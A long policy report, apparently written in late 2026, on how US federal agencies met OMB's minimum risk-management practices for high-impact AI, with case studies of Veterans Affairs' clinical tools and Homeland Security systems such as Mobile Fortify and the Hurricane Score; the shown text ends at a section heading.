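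Their argument explains well why the government needs documents like these, and most of the 2024 practices survived, which suggests that the rules are less fragile than the objection implies. But the argument does not show that a memo should be the only source of the duty to test a dangerous system or stop using it. Congress could put that duty in a statute and leave the details to OMB. The memo would still be an intermediate instrument, but a new director could not remove the duty by signing another memo.

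Congress has considered broader bills. In 2024 the House oversight committee approved the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act, which would have put principles for government AI into law and required public charters for high-risk systems. The same year, a Senate committee approved the PREPARED for AI Act from Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis. It would have required agencies to classify the risks of AI, test and monitor risky systems, and avoid certain uses. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The two SBA bills of 2026 are much narrower, since they concern one agency's disclosures and would not write the minimum practices into law.

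A statute alone would not be enough. Congress required inventories by law in December 2022, but the SBA took more than three years to publish one. A law on the minimum practices would work better if it also required inspectors general to check a sample of high-impact systems each year, including some that agencies had classed as exempt. It could require an agency to suspend a system if it could not produce the test results within a fixed time. The agency at the dam would then know that someone might ask for its flood test results.

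## What agencies had done by the two deadlines

Agencies met neither deadline in full. In December 2024, OMB gave them extra time for probably more than half of the covered uses. By April 2026, extensions were no longer available, and the results ranged from complete answers for 90 systems at Veterans Affairs to no update from the Justice Department.

### December 1, 2024

By mid-December 2024, agencies had completed more than 80 percent of their impact assessments and more than 70 percent of their independent evaluations. Martorana reported that nearly half of the rights-impacting uses also had a process for appealing an outcome or opting out in favour of a human, but gave no percentages for testing or monitoring. Neither Martorana nor the CIO Council said how many systems agencies had stopped.

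These percentages leave out the Justice Department's 124 covered uses, more than a third of the 351 listed in OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. If Justice had finished none of its assessments by mid-December, the government-wide share could have been as low as 52 percent for impact assessments and 45 percent for independent evaluations. Justice did not supply the information needed to calculate the actual shares. On its *AI Inventory* web page, last updated on January 21, 2025, the department wrote that details of its risk mitigation would be "forthcoming".

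The Justice Department had to find its AI systems before it could assess them. In its plan under the 2024 memo, it said it would search its purchasing, privacy and technology records for AI that its offices failed to report. Its inventory then grew from about 15 entries to 241 in one year. The department also had not finished classifying some systems. Its lawyers use many "eLitigation" tools with AI features in work that affects people's rights, but seven weeks after the deadline it was still developing a policy on them.

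The rule that agencies must stop using non-compliant AI had little visible effect in 2024. OMB's 206 extensions let agencies keep running systems with unfinished practices. Agencies also had to bring contracts for covered AI into compliance by December 1 or end them, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's analysis, *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*. Martorana did not mention any contracts that agencies had ended.

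### What agencies planned for April 2026

The 2025 memo required agencies to publish new compliance plans by September 30, 2025, about six months before the second deadline, but many did not. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found roughly 20 plans. Nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor the AI strategy due at the same time.

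The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made one of the clearest promises. Its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) committed it to stop using any high-impact tool that missed the deadline until the tool complied. But HHS gave itself until the end of fiscal year 2026 on September 30, almost six months after the deadline, to develop its waiver procedure and its metrics for recognising high-impact uses. Without settled metrics, it could easily overlook a system it had promised to stop using.

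The General Services Administration (GSA) described in more detail how it would shut down a system. Its governance board and technology office would issue a termination order. Staff would then revoke access, stop the system and secure or destroy its data, and an incident response team would review the effects. GSA also promised to explain each termination. It kept several duties that OMB had dropped from the government-wide rules, including public notice and, for some uses, checks for disparities between groups and a way to opt out where practicable.

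Other departments concentrated on who would do the work. The Department of the Interior (2025) assigned coordinators in each bureau to manage risk assessments and support performance audits before and after launch. The Transportation Department had a committee to advise on safety, rights and security, and a central system for recording high-impact classifications, waivers and plans to reduce risks. The system could record the information OMB wanted, but the department published no update when the deadline came.

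Agencies also had to list the obstacles they faced. Most named poor data, inadequate computing infrastructure, a shortage of people with AI skills, or tight resources. Energy repeated the previous year's complaints almost word for word, including that staff could not use the latest AI tools until FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, approved them. Transportation cited "structural impediments to execution". The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency reported no specific barriers, but mentioned pressure on its funding and staffing.

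In most of these answers, agencies explained why they were not using more AI. They wrote less about why they might fail to assess the AI they already had. Bad data can cause both problems, since an agency without reliable records cannot build a good model or test one. But waiting for permission to use a new chatbot does not delay the independent review of a face recognition tool already in service. The plans were therefore little help in predicting which agencies would miss the deadline.

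### April 3, 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline and compared their replies with their inventories. The table shows where the agencies stood in April 2026.

| Agency | What it reported or published | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answers in all nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, with four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment | Why it withdrew the four |
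| Labor | One high-impact use, with all practices in place | Which other systems it had "paused or discontinued" |
| NASA | One high-impact use, which it said had proper safeguards | Monitoring was in progress and the independent review was incomplete |
| State | Two high-impact uses that met some requirements, and a third that it had retired | Any information about appeals |
| General Services Administration | A late inventory, and a statement that it had not had to terminate anything | The risk level of every use |
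| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact use, after relabelling another | Some of the required practices |
| Energy | No deployed high-impact uses, after relabelling two | Why it changed the labels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | No high-impact uses | Whether they had classified their AI correctly |
| Justice | No update | Whether it had finished the practices it listed as in progress in January |
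| Health and Human Services | No update | The state of its two high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce | No update | Whether they had any high-impact uses to bring into line |

Homeland Security also missed the deadline and posted its update in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

The four departments in the last three rows had very different amounts of work to report. Transportation and Commerce had at most two high-impact uses between them, since AI Analytics attributes 443 of the government's 445 to other agencies. HHS had two. One of them, a system to verify the identities of adults who apply to sponsor unaccompanied children, was still in pre-deployment, according to FedScoop, so the April deadline probably applied to no more than one HHS system. HHS does not appear to have updated its answers since, because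 its inventory page lists files for fiscal year 2025 but none labelled as a later version.

The Justice Department had 114 high-impact uses. In its January inventory, none of the nine at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. Fail-safes and monitoring were also still in progress, and other parts of the department gave similar answers. The FBI's uses include face recognition and automatic vehicle identification, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The department does not appear to have published a later update.

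If any of these systems was in ordinary use on April 4 without an impact assessment, the Justice Department needed a waiver or had to stop using it. The department may have finished the assessments in time without saying so. But eight months after the deadline, the public still cannot tell whether it assessed the police tools on its list, which can lead to someone's arrest.

The Justice Department has not classified its systems consistently either. It uses a tool called PATTERN to predict whether a federal prisoner will commit another crime, and the predictions have affected eligibility for early release. Brookings found that one Justice office listed what appears to be this tool as high-impact, while another listed it as not high-impact. At least one of the labels is probably wrong, unless the offices use the tool for different purposes. The inventory gives no details of how the department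 manages the tool's risks.

### The record at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs had more high-impact AI than any other agency and published the most complete answers. Its 90 deployed uses include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. By September 2024, it already had an ethics assessment tool for AI, and several of its regional health networks had set up or were setting up oversight subcommittees, according to its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*.

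The department's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told Military Times that the department continuously monitors deployed high-impact uses and discontinues any that it cannot bring into compliance. Some inventory entries contain measurements. One tool fills in parts of the memoranda that claims processors write about veterans' exposure to toxic substances. The department reports that the tool is 98.12 percent accurate and has helped with more than 181,000 forms. If that figure refers to whole forms, about 3,400 contained an error, and it would matter how many of those the claims processors caught.

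Some evidence also suggests that monitoring led the Department of Veterans Affairs to fix a model. The department disclosed in 2024 that its REACH VET model was getting worse, and in 2025 it released a new version with additional risk factors, including military sexual trauma, according to Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026).

OMB's combined inventory probably makes Veterans Affairs' record look worse than it is. AI Analytics, which uses that inventory, finds completed testing before deployment for only 45 high-impact uses in the whole government, half the number that Veterans Affairs alone says comply. The most likely explanation is that the inventory leaves out answers the department added around the deadline. If so, the 71 percent and 85 percent figures for missing risk information, from AI Analytics and Brookings, overstate how much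 agencies had left unreported by the end of April. Brookings also counted a deployed system as incomplete if the agency had answered "in process", which is fair because the memo required agencies to have the practices in place by the deadline.

The more serious doubt concerns AI that Veterans Affairs never put on its high-impact list. In June 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General published a full review of the two chat tools it had warned about in January, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians paste patient information into these tools and ask for a summary or a draft note. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues. Seventy-nine were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

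The department had classed Ambient AI Scribe, another product that drafts clinical notes, as high-impact. The scribe listens to appointments and drafts text for the medical record, so the department applied safeguards such as testing before deployment and extra human oversight. It did not apply them to the chat tools. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool composes new text that may go into a patient's record.

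The inspector general cited an outside study of AI-written clinical documentation in which 1.5 percent of the output was invented. The researchers judged 44 percent of these inventions to be major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The output also omitted 3.5 percent of the relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of those omissions were major. The department had no comparable figures for its own tools, whose error rates may differ. The inspector general searched the department's patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mentions of AI. AI may still have caused harm that the search missed, because the form had no category for AI and staff could file an incident under what happened to the patient without mentioning the tool.

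The department can reasonably argue for its classification. A clinician is supposed to check every draft, so the output may not be a principal basis for any decision. The inspector general's staff used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts for the report, and gave the same reason in an appendix for not treating this use as high-impact. But clinicians also check the scribe's drafts, and the department did not exempt the scribe on that ground. It should apply the same test to both products because they do similar work.

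The department's health system accepted two of the three recommendations and agreed in principle with the other. It plans to set rules for clinical use of the chat tools by April 2027, a year after the deadline for high-impact AI. The rules would include assessment before deployment and continued monitoring. The VA Office of Inspector General lists all three recommendations as open. The answers for the 90 systems may well be accurate, but they cover only systems that the department chose to classify as high-impact.

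### Four outcomes that look like compliance

After the deadline, an agency could truthfully say that it had no non-compliant high-impact AI in use if it had carried out the required practices, stopped using the system, or reclassified it as not high-impact. An agency that filled in the form without carrying out the practices properly could make the same statement, but the statement would be false.

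| What the agency did | What an outsider sees in the inventory | What the inventory does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the practices | Answers such as "yes" in the risk fields | The test results and the assessment |
| Only filled in the form | The same answers | That the work was missing or poor |
| Stopped the system | An entry marked as retired or moved back to pre-deployment | Why it stopped, and whether staff still use the system |
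| Relabelled the system | A different label from the one in an earlier version | Often, the reason for the change |

Outsiders who kept the earlier file can usually tell when an agency has relabelled or retired a system. It is harder for them to tell whether an agency did the work carefully or only filled in the form.

An agency's admission that work is unfinished is more informative than a claim that it is done, because an agency has little reason to invent unfinished work. NASA's inventory is therefore better evidence than its statement to FedScoop that proper safeguards were in place. The State Department's blank answers on appeals are also more informative than a vague "yes" would be.

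Someone has to see the documents to confirm that an agency carried out a practice. GAO officials told Military Times that the principle for overseeing AI is "Show me, don't just tell me." They want a paper trail that an independent person can follow, with error rates and a threshold at which the agency will correct or retire the system. Outsiders currently have no good way to check whether the inventory has become a "box-checking exercise" to satisfy OMB, which Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against in July.

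The public record has almost as little evidence on whether the stop-use rule works. Labor did not name the uses it had paused or discontinued. NASA said it had "removed" such uses, which could mean that it switched them off or only took them off the list. State told FedScoop that it had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory showed that it had retired a high-impact use after a pilot. Military Times found that Veterans Affairs did not explain in its inventory why it had retired particular systems.

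None of these agencies publicly said that it had stopped using a particular system because a required practice was missing. The rule may still have had an effect, since an official who expects a system to fail its review may retire it early or never launch it. The four withdrawals at Veterans Affairs could be examples, or those tools may have worked poorly or cost too much. OMB could easily settle the question by adding a field to the inventory for the reason an agency retired a system.

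### Why some agencies did better than others

A shortage of skilled staff is the explanation with the most data behind it. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, and fewer than 3 percent mentioned AI. Listings for AI jobs rose to 318 in 2024, but from the start of 2025 to March 2026 the government posted only 160 listings for full-time AI jobs. Many of its AI specialists were recent hires still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss when the 2025 staff cuts began. Brookings could not determine how many of them left.

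The National Institutes of Health, part of HHS, lost more than 4,000 employees in just over a year, while its AI uses rose from 82 to 124, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). Langevin writes that some Chief AI Officers have dedicated staff and technical expertise, while others hold the post temporarily or alongside an unrelated job. These conditions make delays more likely, but they do not show that a shortage of staff caused any particular delay. Veterans Affairs had only two small central teams working on AI in health care, yet it completed far more entries than any other agency.

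There is less evidence about money. Agencies start preparing their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, which makes it hard to plan for a technology that changes every few months. A central fund for modernising government technology can help, but its legal authority lapsed for two months. These problems affect buying AI at least as much as assessing it. In 2025, GSA arranged for several leading AI companies to offer agencies their models for a dollar or less for a year. Under deals like these, the staff time needed to test a high-impact use can easily cost more than the model.

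The government shutdown of autumn 2025 also cut into the year that agencies had to prepare. OMB postponed the inventories because of it but left the April deadline unchanged. The shutdown probably slowed some reviews, but it is a poor excuse for the missing compliance plans, which were due on September 30, the day before it began. NASA and Justice both mentioned the shutdown when FedScoop asked for their plans.

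Dependence on vendors explains only some of the gaps. According to Brookings, contractors helped develop 72 percent of the deployed systems for which agencies gave this information. An agency may need a vendor's help to describe the training data or test the model, and HHS planned to ask its vendors to do so voluntarily. But an agency can train operators, set up an appeals process and find an independent reviewer without the vendor, so vendors probably did not cause the gaps at NASA and State.

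Officials' own statements are direct evidence that priorities mattered too. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told the inspector general that they had prioritized quick access to chat tools over safeguards they considered impractical. One said that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspector general acknowledged that this was consistent with the 2025 memo, which tells agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to innovation, but pointed out that it also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. In emails released to the ACLU, an unnamed official summed up the new memo for colleagues as "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster". An official who reads the memo that way would have no reason to abandon the safeguards, but might well give new tools more attention than unfinished assessments of old ones.

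Anex-Ries thinks none of this excuses agencies that were still struggling in April 2026, because they had been working on these practices since late March 2024, which Anex-Ries called "a pretty decent runway even for government agencies". The argument is strong for older systems, because an agency that had properly assessed, tested and reviewed a system for the first deadline would have had little left to do for the second, mainly a cost analysis and a signature accepting the risk.

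It applies less well to systems that agencies adopted later. The FBI reported 19 AI uses in 2024 and 50 in 2025, so some of its nine high-impact uses may have been new. But any new ones should have been easier to make compliant, because the FBI could have finished their impact assessments before deploying them.

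## Homeland Security as a test of the rules

The Department of Homeland Security is the hardest case for the minimum practices because its officers use AI to help decide whom to stop, search, monitor and detain. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 AI uses in the inventory the department published in January 2026. Eighty-six were for law enforcement, and the department classed 35 of those as high-impact.

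An error in one of these systems can deprive people of their liberty, and they may have little chance to contest it. Mackler (2026) points out in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that noncitizens have the weakest constitutional protections and that courts defer most to the government on immigration. The department has some good reasons for secrecy, since smugglers could exploit the details of a border system, but it decides for itself what is too sensitive to publish.

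The Department of Homeland Security announced its first AI policies in September 2023, before OMB published a draft of the 2024 memo, so inexperience does not explain its problems. Hysen wrote that where the two sets of rules differed, the department followed the stricter one.

### The 2024 review

In 2024, the share of the department's AI uses classed as safety- or rights-impacting fell from 33 to 20 percent after review, according to New America. Hysen reported 198 uses in total, 158 of them active, and classed 39 (20 percent) as covered. Another 27 had purposes that OMB presumed to be safety- or rights-impacting, but Hysen determined that they did not meet the definitions. Including them gives the original 33 percent.

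At least one of these exemptions was easy to justify. It covered a tool that tells people applying online for a work permit whether their photo is clear enough to print on the card. Applicants can ignore the warning, and the tool has no effect on the permit decision.

The process was also fairly demanding. Officials in each part of the department made an initial classification with their lawyers and technical experts. The offices responsible for information technology, privacy and civil rights then reviewed it, and Hysen made the final decision.

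Hysen left out the Risk Classification Assessment because the department did not consider it AI. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the system after an arrest to estimate whether someone is dangerous or likely to flee, and to recommend whether to detain them. An officer weighs the recommendation with other information. None of the minimum practices applied to the system, although few of the department's tools affect a person's liberty more directly.

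Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called the inventory a "significant achievement" compared with the 2023 version, which listed only 67 uses. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) also gave every use a permanent ID number. But New America found that none of the department's uses offered a way to contest a decision involving AI.

### More tools, and a similar rate of exemption

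*DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the department had 55 high-impact AI uses and another 49 that it had presumed high-impact but determined were not. It had therefore exempted 47 percent of the uses in these two groups, compared with 41 percent in 2024. The figure for the rest of the government was about 14 percent.

The kind of work the department does explains part of this difference. OMB presumes that many policing, immigration and biometric uses are high-impact, so the department has more borderline cases like the photo checker. The new memo also seems to have changed the department's exemption rate only slightly, but the exempt group now included a tool that officers use to find people to arrest.

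ICE has used the tool, Palantir's ELITE, since June 2025. A language model extracts addresses from arrest records and warrants for officers to use as leads. In the inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the department justified the exemption by saying that the AI only extracts and tidies addresses, that officers check the results, and that enforcement decisions depend on a full investigation. According to Hendrix's summary of a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media, ELITE also puts potential deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for the address.

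An officer who relies on the confidence score instead of checking the original warrant may miss a misread house number and go to the wrong address. The department's entry contains no figures on how often officers catch such mistakes. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the department's reliance on human review to avoid the stricter classification is based on a fallacy. The experiments on automation bias give this criticism some support. Varoon Mathur, a former OMB adviser on AI, called the department's classifications "jarring" in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

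The decision on ELITE is also hard to reconcile with Hysen's earlier one on the Hurricane Score, which estimates whether a person will abscond. Hysen classed that score as rights-impacting because it was one of many factors that informed officers' decisions, yet the department exempted ELITE partly because its output was only one part of an investigation. Hysen did exempt the border surveillance towers because their AI only recognised human shapes, but said the result would have been different if it had predicted who belonged to a smuggling group. Extracting an address looks more like recognising a shape, while rating the address as a lead is closer to predicting who belongs to a group.

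### Mobile Fortify

ICE officers use Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. The app captures a face, fingerprints or an identity document and sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose matching systems search government records and return possible matches with names and dates of birth. The Japanese company NEC supplies the face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

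ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025, less than seven weeks after OMB replaced the 2024 memo. The old memo required the practices to be in place before officers used a new rights-impacting tool. The new memo gave agencies a year to prepare, and ICE launched the app during that year.

The public learned about Mobile Fortify from 404 Media, which reported on June 26, 2025 that a leaked email had told officers to use the app on people they could not identify, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The app first appeared in the department's inventory in January 2026. Officers had used it for eight months by then, but in the *Mobile Fortify* entry, ICE answered all nine risk-management questions with some version of "in progress." The unfinished work included testing before deployment, the impact assessment, the independent review, a fail-safe and an appeal process.

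ICE also wrote that it did not "train, test, or evaluate" the AI models, because CBP owns them. This reasonably describes who runs the software, but ICE's use of it still needs testing. CBP uses the same systems to check travellers, who usually stand still in good light and show a document. On the street, an ICE officer may photograph someone who is moving or in shadow. Many of the people officers scan may not be in the records, and any match for them will be false. CBP's results at the border therefore can't show how often ICE will identify the wrong person.

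In at least one documented case, the app misidentified a woman twice during an immigration raid, according to a 404 Media report cited by Hendrix. One case does not establish an error rate, but ICE had claimed that the app's results were a "definitive" determination of immigration status. The department's 2023 directive on face recognition, as Hysen described it, prohibited officers from using a match as the sole basis for enforcement, but officers who believe that a match is definitive have little reason to look for other evidence.

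ICE later updated its answers. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) quotes a June 12 version in which ICE said it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols" for the app. ICE gave no monitoring results or accuracy rate, and still said it did not test or evaluate the models. The article does not report the new answers on the impact assessment or appeals. If ICE also changed those to "yes," it completed that work in under five months, after leaving it unfinished for the previous eight. Officers were using the app throughout.

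### The Hurricane Score

ICE introduced the Hurricane Score much earlier, in February 2019, for people who live in the community under electronic monitoring while their immigration cases continue. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 200,000 people were in the monitoring program in late 2024. A statistical model trained on closed cases scored each person from 1 to 5, with higher scores for those it rated more likely to abscond. Officers considered the score when they reviewed how closely to monitor someone. According to Hysen, the model's inputs included past violations, time in the program and whether the person had a travel document. The January 2026 entry, *Hurricane Score*, also lists age and sex.

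Because Hysen had classified the score as rights-impacting, ICE had to bring it into compliance by December 1, 2024 or shut it down. The review found that, more than five years after launch, ICE was not testing the score enough for bias. Hysen's staff and ICE then compared scores with what people had actually done. Hysen reported that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin, but did not publish the figures. This is one of the clearest cases of the minimum practices leading an agency to run a test it had neglected.

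The test would not have found every problem. Mackler writes that the model also took account of how closely ICE was already monitoring a person, which could create a feedback loop:

1. An officer puts someone under closer monitoring.
2. The model treats the closer monitoring as a sign of risk and raises the score.
3. At the next review, an officer sees the higher score and keeps or tightens the monitoring.

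Closer monitoring also gives ICE more chances to record a missed check-in, which could raise the score again. If this feedback loop affected every group equally, comparing groups would not reveal it. ICE could have looked for it by removing the monitoring level from the model, then checking how much the scores changed and whether they still predicted who absconded.

In January 2026 ICE reported that it had completed the score's testing and impact assessment, and that the Chief AI Officer had carried out the independent review. It also reported that people could not appeal, selecting the answer that "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" ruled an appeal out. OMB's multiple-choice form does not separate these three reasons. A legal bar would be outside ICE's control, but an operational limitation might only mean that appeals would take too much staff time.

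By July, ICE had retired the score. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop she guessed that it had not helped as ICE intended.

ICE had completed most of the work on the Hurricane Score, which had gone through the 2024 review. But the January inventory showed unfinished assessments for three newer tools: Mobile Fortify (launched in May 2025), a licence plate tool (September 2025) and a résumé screener (January 2026). These few examples cannot prove the cause, but they suggest that the 2024 deadline worked better than the year of preparation that followed its replacement.

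### What changed in July

Homeland Security posted its next update in mid-July, more than three months after the April 3 deadline. FedScoop found that the department had generally filled in the risk sections for high-impact uses, but had also changed the classification or status of several systems.

| System | January 2026 | July 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact, with risk answers | Presumed high-impact but determined not, with the answers deleted | None given |
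| Consular Consolidated Database, used to screen visa applications | High-impact | Presumed high-impact but determined not | Not a principal basis for decisions |
| Answer Engine, a screening tool (Transportation Security Administration) | Not classed as high-impact | High-impact, in use from June 11 | None given |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | High-impact, with practices in progress | Pilot, with the answers deleted | None given |
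| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Pre-deployment | Deployed, with a start date of June 2025 | None reported |
| FLIR 280 HD, which detects people in the water (Coast Guard) | High-impact pilot | Retired | None reported |
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | High-impact and deployed | Retired | None reported |
| AI-assisted résumé screening (ICE) | High-impact, with practices in progress | Retired | None reported |

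The two downgrades show that a written reason matters because it gives critics an argument to answer. The department explained that the visa database works as an advanced search of applicants' data. Officers also use its face recognition to look for fraud, so a critic could reply that a match may well decide what an officer does next. CBP gave no reason for downgrading the traveller identity tool. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that this might be "the most troubling entry in the set", because CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence of it.

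The deletion may be consistent with OMB's form, which requires risk answers only for deployed high-impact uses. But the 2025 memo requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and its justification. The reason is missing here, so unless CBP published a summary elsewhere, it did not meet that requirement.

MeriTalk reported that ICE had used the licence plate tool since September 2025 and in January was still working on its impact assessment, independent review, operator training and fail-safe. In July ICE called the tool a pilot, which would exempt it from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer had certified it and its scale and duration were limited. Neither limit is easy to assume, because the tool had been operational for ten months. Biometric Update described "active, widespread use" of an ICE app that scans licence plates, though this may be a different product.

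The Coast Guard's detector is the system in the group most clearly related to safety, because someone in the water could die if it fails to spot them. It had been operational since September 2024, yet the department still listed it as a pilot 16 months later. Agencies do not have to answer the risk questions for pilots, so the public could not learn from the inventory how often the detector missed people or whether it worked in rough seas. Retiring it could also put people at risk if it had been finding some whom crews would have missed. The department could have said in one sentence whether the Coast Guard had found a fault, bought something better or run out of money.

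Critics praised some of the changes. Bowman said the department deserved credit for revisiting its inventory during the year, and Bowman's colleague Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from the attempt. Bowman called the entry for ICE's translation service "what a good disclosure looks like" because it named the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE had taken to reduce them. Bowman also welcomed the upgrade of the Transportation Security Administration's screening tool as a sign that reclassification can work in both directions.

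Both entries still had weaknesses. ICE had been using the translation service in immigration interviews for about a year before it appeared in the inventory. The screening tool went into use in June with appeals marked "not applicable", although Bowman warned that it could contribute to someone being kept off a flight or detained. The memo requires appeals only "when appropriate", but it is hard to see why an appeal would be inappropriate for a passenger wrongly refused boarding.

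### Between April and July

The update listed the practices the department said were in place by the summer, but not when each began. A "yes" could mean that staff finished an assessment in March, before the deadline, or in June. If the June 12 date in EconoTimes is right, some of the work could have been finished up to ten weeks late.

The department listed Mobile Fortify as deployed in both inventories, so officers probably kept using it after April 3. The translation service started in June 2025, so it was also in use throughout. Unless the licence plate tool became a certified pilot by the deadline, it needed finished practices, a waiver or a shutdown. The department did not publish the date the tool's status changed. The department also retired the résumé screener between January and July. The stop-use rule may have been the reason, since the screener's testing was unfinished in January,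 but ICE might have dropped it for another reason.

Anex-Ries told FedScoop that there were "pretty big questions" about what happened in those months. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. It could answer most of the questions by publishing the date it completed each practice.

### Tools missing from the public list

Government records show that the department's inventory has been incomplete before. The immigrants' rights groups Just Futures Law, Pangea Legal Services and Mijente sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Mackler, the records show that ICE had about 42 AI tools internally in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

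The two lists may have counted tools differently, and agencies can withhold some uses for legal reasons, so the gap of 19 does not mean that ICE unlawfully hid 19 systems. The gap also predates the department's overhaul of its inventory later that year. Hysen wrote that by December the department had reviewed systems it had previously kept secret and disclosed at least some information about every use subject to the 2024 memo. CBP's lists have since come closer together. Its internal records from the same period showed 62 active systems, and its public page now lists about 60.

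The inspector general's findings make it less likely that the whole gap has an innocent explanation. In February 2025 the office reported that the department had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's face recognition system, according to Nextgov. EconoTimes reports that the department had no formal justification for excluding them. All 66 were in the department's own internal inventory, so managers had not simply failed to notice them.

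Even with a complete list of AI uses, people would not know whether AI had been used in their own cases. Mackler describes a tool called Asylum Text Analytics, which flags asylum applications for further scrutiny. Applicants do not learn that the tool has flagged them, and officers need special authorisation to raise its findings in an interview. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, the department's agency that decides these applications, expanded the tool nationally before approving the privacy assessment that federal law requires.

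### The October critique and the department's reply

In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued on October 21 that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, they also argued that the inventory gives the public too little detail to judge the risks and effects of particular systems.

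GAO reported in February that the department's January inventory contained the required information, but it did not check whether the systems worked or the practices were complete. "In progress" is a valid answer on OMB's form, so ICE could fill in every field for Mobile Fortify without finishing any of the work.

The changes since January support the first part of the critique. The department updated its inventory months late, gave no reason for downgrading the traveller tool and had listed a translation service as pre-deployment while officers were using it. The second part is as much a criticism of OMB as of the department, because OMB does not ask agencies for error rates or test results.

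The blank fields in the January inventory are weaker evidence. Hendrix found the risk-management fields more than 80 percent empty, but the department did not have to answer those questions for 183 of the 238 uses (77 percent), because it had not classed them as high-impact. Most of the blanks therefore come from the department's decisions about which systems to exempt.

The department defends its practices by citing its internal rules. For *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Wilkinson (2026) asked ICE about a $125 million contract with Thomson Reuters Special Services to monitor one million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour before it happens. An ICE spokesperson said the agency's AI was subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements. ICE also said it would assess any AI used under the contract against the department's AI directive, which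 prohibits improper large-scale surveillance.

A revised version of that directive, which took effect in September 2026, keeps the prohibition but lets the Chief AI Officer waive any requirement, including the bans on particular uses. A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", so the officer should still have to follow OMB's process to waive a minimum practice. The department's own surveillance ban lacks that protection because it goes beyond the minimum practices. Levinson-Waldman told Wilkinson that a competent officer could write a justification explaining away any conflict with other policies. Bowman objected that the officer could lift a ban without consulting the privacy or civil rights offices, notifying Congress or the public, or setting an expiry date.

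## What the record implies for more capable AI

Most of the AI that agencies have assessed so far does one job, such as matching a face or estimating a patient's risk. A general-purpose chatbot can help with almost any office task. An agent is software that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as email or a database, often before anyone has read its output.

### Chatbots and agents in federal offices

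Most of the largest agencies have already given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. More than 25 agencies use USAi, a platform where staff can try out generative AI tools, and the General Services Administration (GSA) plans to add 16 more by the end of 2026, as Bordoloi (2026) reported in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*.

Figures on agents are scarcer, and the largest comes from a company that sells them. According to *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google, defense staff have deployed more than half a million custom agents on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. They built 40,000 in the first week, although the Pentagon's chief AI officer had expected a handful. Many may do little more than answer questions about a set of documents. The Defense Department publishes no inventory,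 so outsiders cannot tell how many affect safety or rights.

The 2025 memo's definition of AI includes software agents but sets no separate rules for them, so an agent used for a high-impact purpose must meet the same seven practices as a face-matching tool. In May 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and foreign partners published a guide to adopting agents carefully. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) called it the first federal guidance devoted to the cybersecurity risks of agents. The guide concerns risks such as the extra openings that agents give intruders, rather than whether agents make good decisions about people or dams.

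### One model, thousands of uses

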